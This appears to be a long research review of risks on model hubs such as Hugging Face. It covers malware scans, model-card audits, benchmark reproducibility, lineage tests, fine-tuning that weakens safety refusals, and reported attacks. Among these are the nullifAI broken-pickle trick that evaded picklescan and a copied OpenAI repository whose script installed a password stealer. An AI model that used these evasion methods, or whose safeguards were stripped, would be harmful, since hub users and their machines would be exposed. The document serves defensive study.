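Siddiq and colleagues also searched for known signs of malware with a fourth program, YARA, which found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories. But 83% of the matches were for the signature of a 3D-graphics file format. Most of the others were for text associated with detecting virtual machines, which some malware does to avoid analysis. In their conclusion, they call such matches malicious code, but in their results they say the matches are not clear evidence of malware, which seems the better reading.

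Four model-file scanners, including ModelScan and picklescan, found nothing in the code that runs during loading, but they are designed for other files. Nobody has reported how many of these roughly 46,000 repositories contain malicious Python code.

Readers can similarly confuse risky files with malicious ones when interpreting other large numbers. Casey and colleagues inserted their own code into 96% of the 10,528 files they tried and called those files exploitable. This shows that an attacker could alter a copy of almost any such file, not that anyone had done so. For ONNX files, the victim would also have to run the inserted text separately.

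### What the scans cannot see

Scans that run models miss code that stays inactive during the test. When Ali and Case tried ModelShield on the 84 models that Kellas and colleagues had classed as malicious, it missed 37. Of those, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, mostly just printing a message. Nine needed Windows or software missing from the test machine, four were broken, and one had the wrong label. It makes sense to exclude the 23 harmless models from a count of attacks, but an attacker could deliberately keep code inactive during a scan.

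The tools also had to leave some models out. ModelShield handled only files up to 5 gigabytes. Digregorio and colleagues excluded about 12% of the files they collected because those files needed extra software. They monitored the rest only during loading, so their tool would have missed any code that ran later, when somebody used the model.

None of these scans looks for hidden behaviour in the weights. A backdoored model makes the same requests to the operating system as a clean one. Even a model trained to upload credentials only writes the command as text, and a scan includes no other software that would run it.

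The number of malicious uploads is also a poor measure of how likely users are to encounter one. Of the 41 malicious models ModelShield found, 35 had no downloads at the time. That figure doesn't account for later downloads, and a scan of new uploads would not detect an attacker replacing the files in an old, popular repository.

Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of them, or 22%, in 5,040 projects. A flag does not mean a model is malicious, and the flagged model with the most references was a test model from Hugging Face itself. But the results show how far a risky file can spread. Publishers had built 419 other models on 136 of the flagged ones, and only 43 of the 419 were flagged themselves.

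## Audits of what model cards say and leave out

Users depend on the model card to learn what data went into a model, where it fails and which uses its publisher advises against, because a scan of the files cannot reveal these things. Several research teams have audited cards to find out how often they contain this information.

### The state of the cards in 2022

The best-known audit, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), found that 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

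Liang and colleagues wrote a program that searched each card for keywords associated with particular sections. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

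The evaluation sections tended to give scores for a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for.

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, read fewer cards more closely. Two of them sorted the sections of 378 randomly chosen cards from July 2022 into the categories of the original template and checked whether the text under each heading matched it. A heading for intended use appeared in 52.4% of cards, but 31% of all cards had the heading with nothing under it, so only about a fifth said anything there. Sections on ethical considerations and on caveats and recommendations each appeared in one card (0.3%). With a sample of this size, the true share could be as high as 1.5%, which is still small.

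Cards have become more common since then. By August 2025, 67% of models on Hugging Face had one, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The median card was about 238 words long, which is short for a document meant to cover nine sections.

### Popular models and their documentation

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to see whether better cards attract more users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each took about 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

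Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and got different results. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the earlier batch, but the holiday also fell within the later batch's three weeks and should have affected the comparison models too. The trial is weak evidence that cards increase downloads, and it did not test whether anyone used a model more carefully after reading its card.

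A much larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular 80%. The popular models did have longer cards, with more code examples and more links to papers and source code. None of the study's 31 features recorded whether a card discussed limitations or safety, so a longer card may just contain better instructions for running the model.

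A model's popularity seems to be a poor guide to how much safety information its card contains, at least among models that are already popular. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted safety-related words in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in that count. The developer mattered more, as cards from Meta and Google contained many such words, while cards for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), an earlier audit with human raters, also found no significant difference between the cards of popular and less popular models on Hugging Face.

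### What recent cards report

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) scored 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 categories, marking each category as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, its test results and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and uses to avoid, but they often mentioned safety and bias only superficially.

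These figures are much higher than those from 2022, but they don't show that cards improved by that much. Mamirov and colleagues say only that their sample covers diverse types and sizes of model, so it may not resemble the hub as a whole. They also count a category as covered if the card mentions it anywhere, even in passing.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, looked more closely at ten cards. Earlier studies had praised five of them, including those for the speech-recognition model Whisper and the language model Falcon-180B. The other five were for models that were trending in early 2025. They compared the cards with 43 requirements, most of them from published guidelines on AI ethics. All ten cards explained the quality of the training or test data, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None, including the five that had been praised, explained how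 the developer protected the model against outside attacks. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these practices are.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) examined model cards for fine-tuned language models in October 2026. It covered the 100 most downloaded models and a random 200 of the next 4,900. In the random sample, 73% of the cards gave test results, but only three (1.5%) gave results from more than one training run. In the top 100, 49% gave test results, and none gave results from more than one run.

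The number of training runs matters because two runs with the same data and settings can produce models of different quality, depending on a random starting number called the seed. Choi and colleagues trained one model many times to detect false answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but around one in five fell below the required standard, and several did little better than guessing. No card in either sample reported how often runs fail.

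This gap mostly affects people who repeat the training on their own data, because anyone who downloads the finished model gets the one the publisher tested. But a publisher can train several models, test them all and release the one with the highest score, and that score may be partly due to luck. Two cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three, but readers could not tell if other publishers had done the same without saying so.

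### Safety statements that nobody can check

Chae and colleagues found safety-specific content in the documentation of 75.2% of the 500 models, but much of it was too general to be useful. A typical warning is that a model "may generate harmful content", which is true of almost any language model and which no test result could contradict. To check a safety claim, a reader needs to know which test the developer used, what counted as a failure and how often the model failed. It also helps to know whether the testers tried to get around the safeguards, for instance by asking for harmful instructions as part of a story.

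A reported score can also be hard to interpret. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports of test results, uses the language model OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct as an example. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes more about its models than most companies do, but the documentation gave safety performance only as a single average over six datasets. Readers could not tell how the model did on toxicity, bias or false statements. A model that scores 95 on five tests and 25 on the sixth averages about 83, as does a model that scores 83 on all six. The difference matters to someone whose application depends on the sixth test.

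An audit that asks only whether a card mentions safety would count both the general warning and the average as present.

### Technical reports

Developers of large models often publish a technical report as well as a card, and the report usually has room for more detail. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight language models, chosen at random from 64 linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's `transformers` library. Eight of the 40 included a third-party evaluation. This could be of any kind, such as the independent human evaluation in the Mistral 7B report, so fewer than eight may have included an outside safety test.

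Comparisons with other models were often unreliable too. Twenty-two reports copied at least some of the other models' scores from other publications, where the test conditions may have been different. Only eight reran the other models under one set-up. Four reports, all from before 2024, mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread of results between runs. Skipping a second run is understandable, since at this scale it can cost as much as the first, but a report could still state that its results come from a single run.

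Reports also left out much of what went into the models. Twenty-nine gave the amount of training text, and 12 gave the computing power used. Only two described the mix of training data well enough for someone else to assemble it. Reporting across the whole library is probably worse, because 80 of its 171 model designs had no linked paper and so could not be included in the sample.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed how developers document their technical safeguards. It found that developers generally do not report tamper resistance, or how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards by changing the model. People who download a version that a stranger has fine-tuned have reason to want this information, since the fine-tuning may have accidentally weakened the safeguards.

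### How the method affects the count

The audits give very different answers to the simple question of how many cards report test results.

| Audit | Cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 at random, July 2022 | A section on metrics | 6.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111, October 2022 | Keywords for an evaluation section | 15.4% |
| Choi and colleagues | 98 of the most downloaded fine-tuned language models, October 2026 | Any test results | 49% |
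| Choi and colleagues | 198 others from the top 5,000, October 2026 | Any test results | 73% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of various kinds, 2025 | Any mention of evaluation metrics | Over 90% |

These figures differ partly because the audits covered different models at different dates and used different definitions. None of them is a good estimate for all of Hugging Face today.

Keyword searches can cover tens of thousands of cards, but they miss information under unexpected names. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage instructions. Keywords also produce false hits. In the list published by Chae and colleagues, the terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons include any word beginning with "capabilit". A card describing a model's "coding capabilities" would therefore count as mentioning these weapons. It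 would also count towards information security, because "capabilities" is on the list for that category too. These were the two most common categories, with 256 and 288 of the 500 models, probably in part because of the shared keyword. Such errors also make the finding about popularity less certain, since they can hide a real relationship.

Programs that extract information into fixed fields can fail in a similar way. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used one to produce machine-readable inventories for 97,940 models. The program reported a meaningful description for only 211 of them. That is hard to believe given the typical length of a card, and the program probably missed descriptions that were there. It also gave almost every model the same score for one category, which suggests the score reflected the program more than the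 models.

Human raters can recognise an empty section or an irrelevant paragraph, but they are slow, so their samples are small. They also disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters when most answers are the same. If two raters each say "yes" at random to 20% of cards, they will agree on about 68% of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters of the 378 cards reached a kappa of 0.79 and settled their disagreements by discussion.

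Türkoğlu used language models as coders. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report and had to supply an exact quotation for each answer, and Grok 4.7 decided the cases where they disagreed. A script confirmed that the quotations appeared in the reports, which guards against invented evidence but not against misreading a real quotation. Kappa was between 0.73 and 0.88 for several items, including third-party evaluation, but only 0.30 for the description of training data, so the figure of two reports out of 40 is uncertain. No person had checked the coding, and even high agreement between language models doesn't establish that it is accurate, since they may misread the same passages in the same way.

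### Cards that software writes

Software now writes many cards, at least in part. In Choi and colleagues' random sample, half the cards used a template that Hugging Face's training program fills in automatically with the training settings, seed and test score of one run. Of the cards that listed a seed, 84% listed 42, the program's default. This information is useful, and the program is less likely than a person to record it incorrectly. But producing it takes little effort, so a detailed list of settings is not a sign that the publisher took care over the card.

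Few model cards had a section on environmental impact in 2022, and about 85% of those sections came from automatic training tools that also wrote part of the card. Such tools can record what happened during training, but they can't determine what the model is for or where it might do harm.

A language model can also be used to draft those sections. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built two tools and tested them on 48 popular models with long, detailed cards. One tool, MCTidy, rearranges an existing card to fit the standard template. It kept most of the original information, but in 15 of the 48 cards it invented intended users, often listing groups such as researchers, developers, businesses and educators. In another 15 cases it added unsupported text on ethics, which in ten cards included the template's own instructions for the section.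 The rearranged card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat contained broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original.

The other tool, MCGenie, writes a new card from the files in the repository and any paper about the model. In some places it added useful information. The section on preparing the test data was empty in 36 of the 48 original cards, but in only 20 of MCGenie's. However, the section on caveats was empty in 12 of MCGenie's cards, compared with three of the originals. Much of the information came from the papers. When Toma and colleagues removed the paper from the 26 repositories that had one, 18 of the resulting cards had nothing on ethical considerations.

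MCGenie can therefore save readers from searching through a paper, but it cannot supply results for tests that nobody ran. Results for combinations of factors, such as age and sex together, were missing from 44 of the 48 original cards and 41 of the generated ones. Many models on hubs have no paper, and a generated card for one of them is likely to consist mainly of technical settings, empty sections and guesses.

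Toma and colleagues report that 26 of the 48 generated cards (54%) contained no errors. But their judges were language models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the cards. The judges usually checked a section only against the files the card cited. About 60% of the errors they found were statements that did not match the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were unsupported guesses.

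Some of the mismatches began with the developers' own documents. For the language model BLOOM, the settings file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens and the paper gives 250,680. An audit of completeness would accept either number on a card, because it checks only whether the card states a vocabulary size. The same applies to a test score, a list of training data or a claim that the developer checked for bias. These audits can find missing information, but a complete card could still be wrong throughout.

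## Tests of whether model cards are accurate

A claim on a model card can fail a check for three reasons. It may be false, meaning it was never true of the published files. It may be outdated, meaning it was true of an earlier version or of the base model but not of the current files. Or it may be irreproducible, meaning the publisher did get that result but the card omits details that others need to reproduce it.

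A user who repeats a test and gets a lower score usually can't tell why. Researchers have some figures on how often test results disagree, but none of the studies below estimates what share of model cards is false or outdated.

### Different models under the same name

*Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy figures that four collections published for 36 image classifier designs, without rerunning the tests. The collections were TensorFlow Model Garden, Keras Applications, Torchvision and the ONNX Model Zoo, and each design appeared in at least two of them.

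For the ten designs with the largest gaps, the accuracy of the best and worst copies differed by 1.23 to 2.62 percentage points. The test set has 50,000 images, so one point means 500 more mistakes. Keras reported 76.6% accuracy for its copy of a network called ResNet V1 152, and Torchvision reported 78.31% for its copy. Torchvision's copy of a smaller network in the same family scored 77.37%, so a user who chose the larger network from Keras would have got a slower and less accurate model than the smaller one from Torchvision.

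Montes and colleagues also counted the calculations each copy performs, as a measure of speed. The ten largest gaps between copies ranged from 9% to 131%. The largest arose because ONNX had mislabelled version 1.1 of a network called SqueezeNet, which performs far fewer calculations, as version 1.0. Other gaps came from deliberate choices by the maintainers. TensorFlow's copies of ResNet V2 took larger images than the original design, and TensorFlow had documented this. Keras had changed the design of one network, and its copy had slightly higher reported accuracy than ONNX's with fewer calculations. A well-known network's name on a model card may therefore mean only that the publisher started from that design.

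### Why honest scores fail to reproduce

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search software uses these models to match questions with documents. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) ranks embedding models on a public leaderboard, which used to take its scores from the publishers' own model cards. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes how the leaderboard moved to a central collection of verified results, and why many reported scores were hard to reproduce.

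The main difficulty was that each model needs its input in a particular form. The E5 models need the word "query:" before each question and "passage:" before each document. Other models need a different instruction for each type of task, in some cases only on questions and in others on documents as well. Only some models normalise their output, which means scaling every vector to the same length. One model loads a different adapter for each task.

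The BGE models scored significantly lower in the maintainers' tests than their publisher had reported. The maintainers reproduced the reported scores after adding support for prefixes. A tester who stopped after the first attempt could have wrongly concluded that the publisher had exaggerated. Chung and colleagues do not say how many models had this problem, or whether there were scores they could never reproduce.

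Members of the public submit many of the results. Each model must have a documented implementation, each result must record the exact versions of the model, data and test code, and other people review the submission. This lets anyone repeat the test, but "verified" doesn't mean that the maintainers have repeated every one. For models that run only on a company's servers, the maintainers have to trust that the company keeps serving the same model.

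A score can also become outdated when the benchmark changes. For example, MTEB's maintainers sometimes find mislabelled or duplicate examples and release a corrected version of a dataset. If a card gives only the benchmark's name, readers cannot tell which version the publisher used.

Even a score that anyone can reproduce may mislead if the model trained on data from the same sources as the test. MTEB now reports what share of its datasets a model did not train on:

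z = 1 − (datasets used in training / all datasets in the benchmark)

At first, the leaderboard displayed only models with a z of 100% and models whose training data was unknown. Users objected that this punished openness, because it hid models whose publishers admitted to training on one of the datasets but kept those whose publishers disclosed nothing. The maintainers then replaced the filter with a more detailed display.

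### How far testers disagree

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results come from leaderboards, testing programs and community contributions, and some are for models that can't be downloaded.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare it with. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5%. For example, three organisations reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, a gap that could easily change which of two competing models looks better.

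Scores depend on settings such as the temperature and the maximum answer length, so a gap between scores doesn't show that anyone misreported. 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat them. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers had given none of the basic settings, while the outsiders had given about a sixth of them on average.

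Some of the disagreement may also come from how Reuel and colleagues combined their sources. Different sites use different names for the same model or benchmark, and the software that matches the names can make mistakes. In one of their examples, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a test of general knowledge, and another organisation, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the example does not specify which, so the two may have tested different models.

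The 52% figure can't be applied to the far larger number of scores reported by only one source, because models that attract several testers are not typical. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues tried to reproduce the claims of 148 models and could not do so for many of them. Their study is closer to a direct test of model cards, but it has the same ambiguity as the first tests of BGE.

### Reflection 70B

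In September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Its card described it as "(currently) the world's top open-source LLM" and credited a new training technique that taught the model to notice and correct its own mistakes.

VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published results for the released weights on 7 September, a day after the announcement. Artificial Analysis said the model had scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B on a common benchmark and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong. According to The Decoder (2024), he said that the files on Hugging Face were a mixture of several models and that the version on his company's own system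 did better.

Shumer then gave selected testers access to a private version over the internet. Artificial Analysis found its performance impressive but below the original claims, and said it could not verify which model it was testing. The company's statement is in a Hugging Face discussion opened by the user Enigrand, titled *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*. Later uploads of the weights also did worse than the private version.

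In *update the model card to reflect the non-reproducibility of benchmarks*, clem, a Hugging Face employee, proposed deleting the card's line about the world's top model and the picture of its test results.

On 10 September Shumer apologised, writing, "I got ahead of myself when I announced this project" (Tom's Guide, *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*, 2024). Glaive, which had supplied the training data, later published an investigation that found a bug in the test code had inflated the scores on two mathematics benchmarks (VentureBeat, *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report*). Shumer also acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*, 2024).

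The card's performance claims were therefore false, by the publisher's own account, but this does not show that anyone intended to deceive. Some users accused Shumer of fraud and alleged that the private version sometimes passed their questions to Anthropic's model Claude, because the replies seemed to refer to Claude. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, said that he could reproduce some of this behaviour but denied that the system had used Claude or filtered out particular words. He also said that the private version had run on Glaive's machines and that Shumer had no access to its code or servers. The published weights cannot be used to check the allegation, because it concerns a system that outsiders could not inspect.

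People discovered the false claim quickly because it was extraordinary and the weights were public. An ordinary fine-tuned model with a slightly inflated score is unlikely to attract the same attention.

### Testing whether one model came from another

A card's claim about its base model matters because some detectors for planted backdoors need the true base model, and because a security flaw in a base model may pass to its descendants. Hubs do not check the claim. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the claim can be wrong without any dishonesty, for instance because a third party re-uploaded the model and left something out.

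Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' answers. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model fairly little, so a derived model tends to continue a text in the same way as its parent. The test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses some control models, which have a similar purpose to the claimed parent but are unrelated to the suspect.
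2. The tester collects random, short, unfinished texts. The next word must be hard to predict. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model would continue it with "be".
3. The suspect, the claimed parent and the controls each give their most likely next token for every text.
4. The tester calculates how often the suspect agrees with the claimed parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
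5. A statistical test determines whether the agreement with the claimed parent is higher than the agreement with every control by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the claimed parent on 40% of texts and with the closest control on 30%. The usual test for comparing two such rates calculates

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

where μ and μᵢ are the two rates, p is their average and T is the number of texts. With 1,000 texts, z is about 4.7, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tests. With 100 texts, z is only about 1.5, and chance would produce such a gap about 7% of the time, so the tester could not draw a conclusion. Because every extra control gives chance another opportunity, the method also applies stricter limits when there are more controls. With ten controls, the strongest of the ten results must have a probability below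 0.5%, and the weakest must still be below 5%.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion weights each. They mostly had the test pick the parent from a list, which is harder than checking the parent named on a card. With 3,000 texts, 90 to 95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true relationships. When they gave it one claimed parent to check, almost every confirmation was correct, but it still missed about as many true relationships. A positive result is therefore good evidence for a card's claim, but a negative result is much weaker evidence against it, because heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship.

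As the number of texts increased, the test found more true parents but also made more false matches, because it began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models trained on similar data. Poorly chosen controls caused more errors. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the named parents were correct in the set of larger, general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% in a more varied set of small ones. A medical model will resemble other medical models more than general ones, so its controls need to include other medical models. Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against publishers who try to evade it.

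### Newer lineage tests

Many models on hubs descend from a chain of others, and a test that names only one parent will miss the rest. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead produce a list of likely ancestors. Their method tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the model being traced. If so, it adds the closest one to the list and repeats the test on the remaining candidates until none is unusually close. They prove that, with enough texts, the list will contain every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

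Agreement between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. Ogawa and colleagues look for traces of training data instead. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it trained on, and its descendants partly keep this increase. If model B fits one extra task better than model A and is otherwise similar, B probably came from A. The method works best when the tester has the actual training examples, which hub users rarely have. It also assumes the tester knows every task that any model in the family was trained on.

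People who have downloaded a model can compare its weights directly with those of other models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model and compares that sample with stored samples from 37 well-known base models. It gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear, because its developers consider a false accusation worse than missing a relationship between two models.

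| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from all the models | Over 600, up to 4 billion weights | 90–95% of named parents correct, 80–90% of relationships found |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from all the models | 455, up to 3 billion weights | With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list held both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 names on average |
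| Ogawa and colleagues, main method | Probabilities the models assign to given texts, and examples of each training task | 25 small family trees the researchers built | 74% of parents correct with the training examples, 56% with similar examples |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Part of the weights | 13 models with well-documented parents | All 13 parents correct, no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |

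The perfect score in the last row comes from a small test of 13 models and 107 unrelated pairs, so the tool could still miss about a fifth of true relationships and wrongly match nearly 3% of unrelated pairs. It also has known gaps. It found no match for a model whose developers had added extra layers to the original. It can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the two share no weights. A publisher could also defeat three of the tool's four measures by rearranging the weights.

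ModelDNA can also check the stated proportions of a merged model. People often make a new model by merging several others, in effect taking a weighted average of their parameters. The publisher of Monarch-7B stated proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The card was accurate in that case, but the tool still labelled the result "ambiguous" because two of the three parents were so alike that it could not rule out other explanations.

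All four studies used models whose parents the researchers believed they knew. Measuring a test's accuracy requires this, but it means the studies do not show how often a card's base-model field is wrong.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Lineage tests have already led to public accusations. In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI compared Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights in the attention component were spread in each layer. The two models' curves across layers had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in exact proportion. Bin Adil and Aamir report that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, and derived models above 0.9.

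Huawei denied that it had derived Pangu from Qwen. The group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it during the dispute. The correlation is evidence of an unusual similarity, but a single unverified measure from an anonymous source is not enough to establish copying. Bin Adil and Aamir add that people argued for days about the figure of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores for unrelated models.

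In a June 2024 case with a clearer outcome, investigators showed that a project called Llama3-V was substantially a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. These disputes arose because someone was suspicious enough to investigate, so they are not evidence of how common false claims of origin are.

### Licences

If the base-model field is wrong or blank, the licence on the card may be wrong too. A base model's licence can restrict commercial use, further modification or redistribution, and those restrictions may also apply to models made from it. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a startup that fine-tunes another company's model, claims to have trained it from scratch and so avoids the original terms. A user who relied on the startup's card would believe they had permissions that the startup had no right to give.

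Checking a model's stated licence properly means tracing its ancestry beyond the immediate parent. Ogawa and colleagues point out that the owner of a base model may have rights over its grandchildren and later descendants. They add that similarity between two models is not enough to support a licence claim, which also depends on which model came first. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they present licence checks as a use for their tests, but neither group measures how often a derived model's stated licence conflicts with that of its base. A lineage test could not settle such a conflict by itself, because someone would still have to read both licences.

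### Safety claims after further training

A derived model may inherit its base model's reputation for safety, and its card may link to the base model's safety tests or copy text from the original card. But fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even if the new training data is harmless.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, on two popular sets of general questions and answers from which the safety-related questions had been removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds. Each run made five passes through the data, and after each pass they gave the model 440 unsafe requests, on subjects such as hate speech, crime and unqualified medical advice. In every case,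 the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more of these requests than the originals did.

Earlier experiments had similar results. Fraser and colleagues cite one in which training on school mathematics problems weakened a Llama 2 model's safeguards, and another in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. Deliberate attempts to remove safeguards do far more damage. In one study, models that had refused every unsafe request refused only about 1% after researchers trained them on harmful examples.

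To test whether the training process itself caused the decline in safety, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers. Its safety declined much less than it had with the human-written answers, so the new content or style of those answers seems to cause most of the harm. This is a problem because people usually fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

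In the same experiments, safety scores varied with the set-up. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model complied with 73% of the unsafe requests with one random seed and 82% with another, using the same data and settings. Raising the temperature made the Llama models less safe on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, and the fine-tuned models' scores varied more than the originals'. A publisher who trains once and tests once could report an unusually good or bad result without knowing it.

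A single percentage also does not show how harmful the replies are. A language model judged whether each reply complied with the request, and it counted at least one essentially harmless reply as compliant. After fine-tuning, the Mistral model's hateful replies became more toxic on average and more varied, while the Llama model's replies changed less in toxicity, even though it complied more often.

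These results show that a safety claim can easily become outdated when someone fine-tunes a model, but they come from two small models, and other models or training data may give different results. To find out how often this happens on hubs, researchers would need to count the derived models whose cards repeat the original's safety results, and retest them. Users who depend on a model to refuse certain requests should test the exact version they plan to run, several times, at the temperature they will use.

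## Reported attacks through malicious uploads and false names

An attacker can reach a hub's users by opening an account and uploading files, without breaking into anything. Researchers, most of them at security companies, have described several attackers who did this and have shown how account names can mislead people.

### Pickle files broken on purpose

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when loaded. Hugging Face had flagged none of them. Most looked like harmless tests, but JFrog called ten "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article that l33tdawg (2024) reposted.

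In February 2025, ReversingLabs, another security company, described two more models that Hugging Face's checks had missed, and named the technique "nullifAI". Neither repository imitated a known model, and the name of one was a long row of zeros. Their PyTorch files contained a reverse shell, which would have connected the user's machine to a fixed internet address.

PyTorch normally packs its pickle data in a ZIP archive, but these files used the 7z format. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why picklescan did not flag them. Their pickle data also broke off soon after the harmful instructions. Python carries out pickle instructions one at a time, so it would run the reverse shell before it reached the broken part and reported an error. Picklescan, however, checked that the whole file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions.

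ReversingLabs confirmed this with its own pickle file, which wrote a short text to disk when loaded. Picklescan flagged the file. The researchers then broke the file by inserting one byte just before its end, and picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Loading the broken file still wrote the text to disk.

The 7z archive also made the attack less likely to work, because PyTorch's normal loading function cannot open 7z files. A victim would have had to unpack the file some other way. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept. It gave no download count and named no victims. It reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

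### A copied model card and fake popularity

In the most widely reported case, an account called Open-OSS published a copy of Privacy Filter, a model from OpenAI. On 7 May 2026, the copy was the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

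The model card linked to OpenAI's real documentation and differed from OpenAI's own card in only one place, where it told users to download the repository and run a script. While the script displayed fake training output, a function named as if it checked file integrity fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this started a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without any message. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

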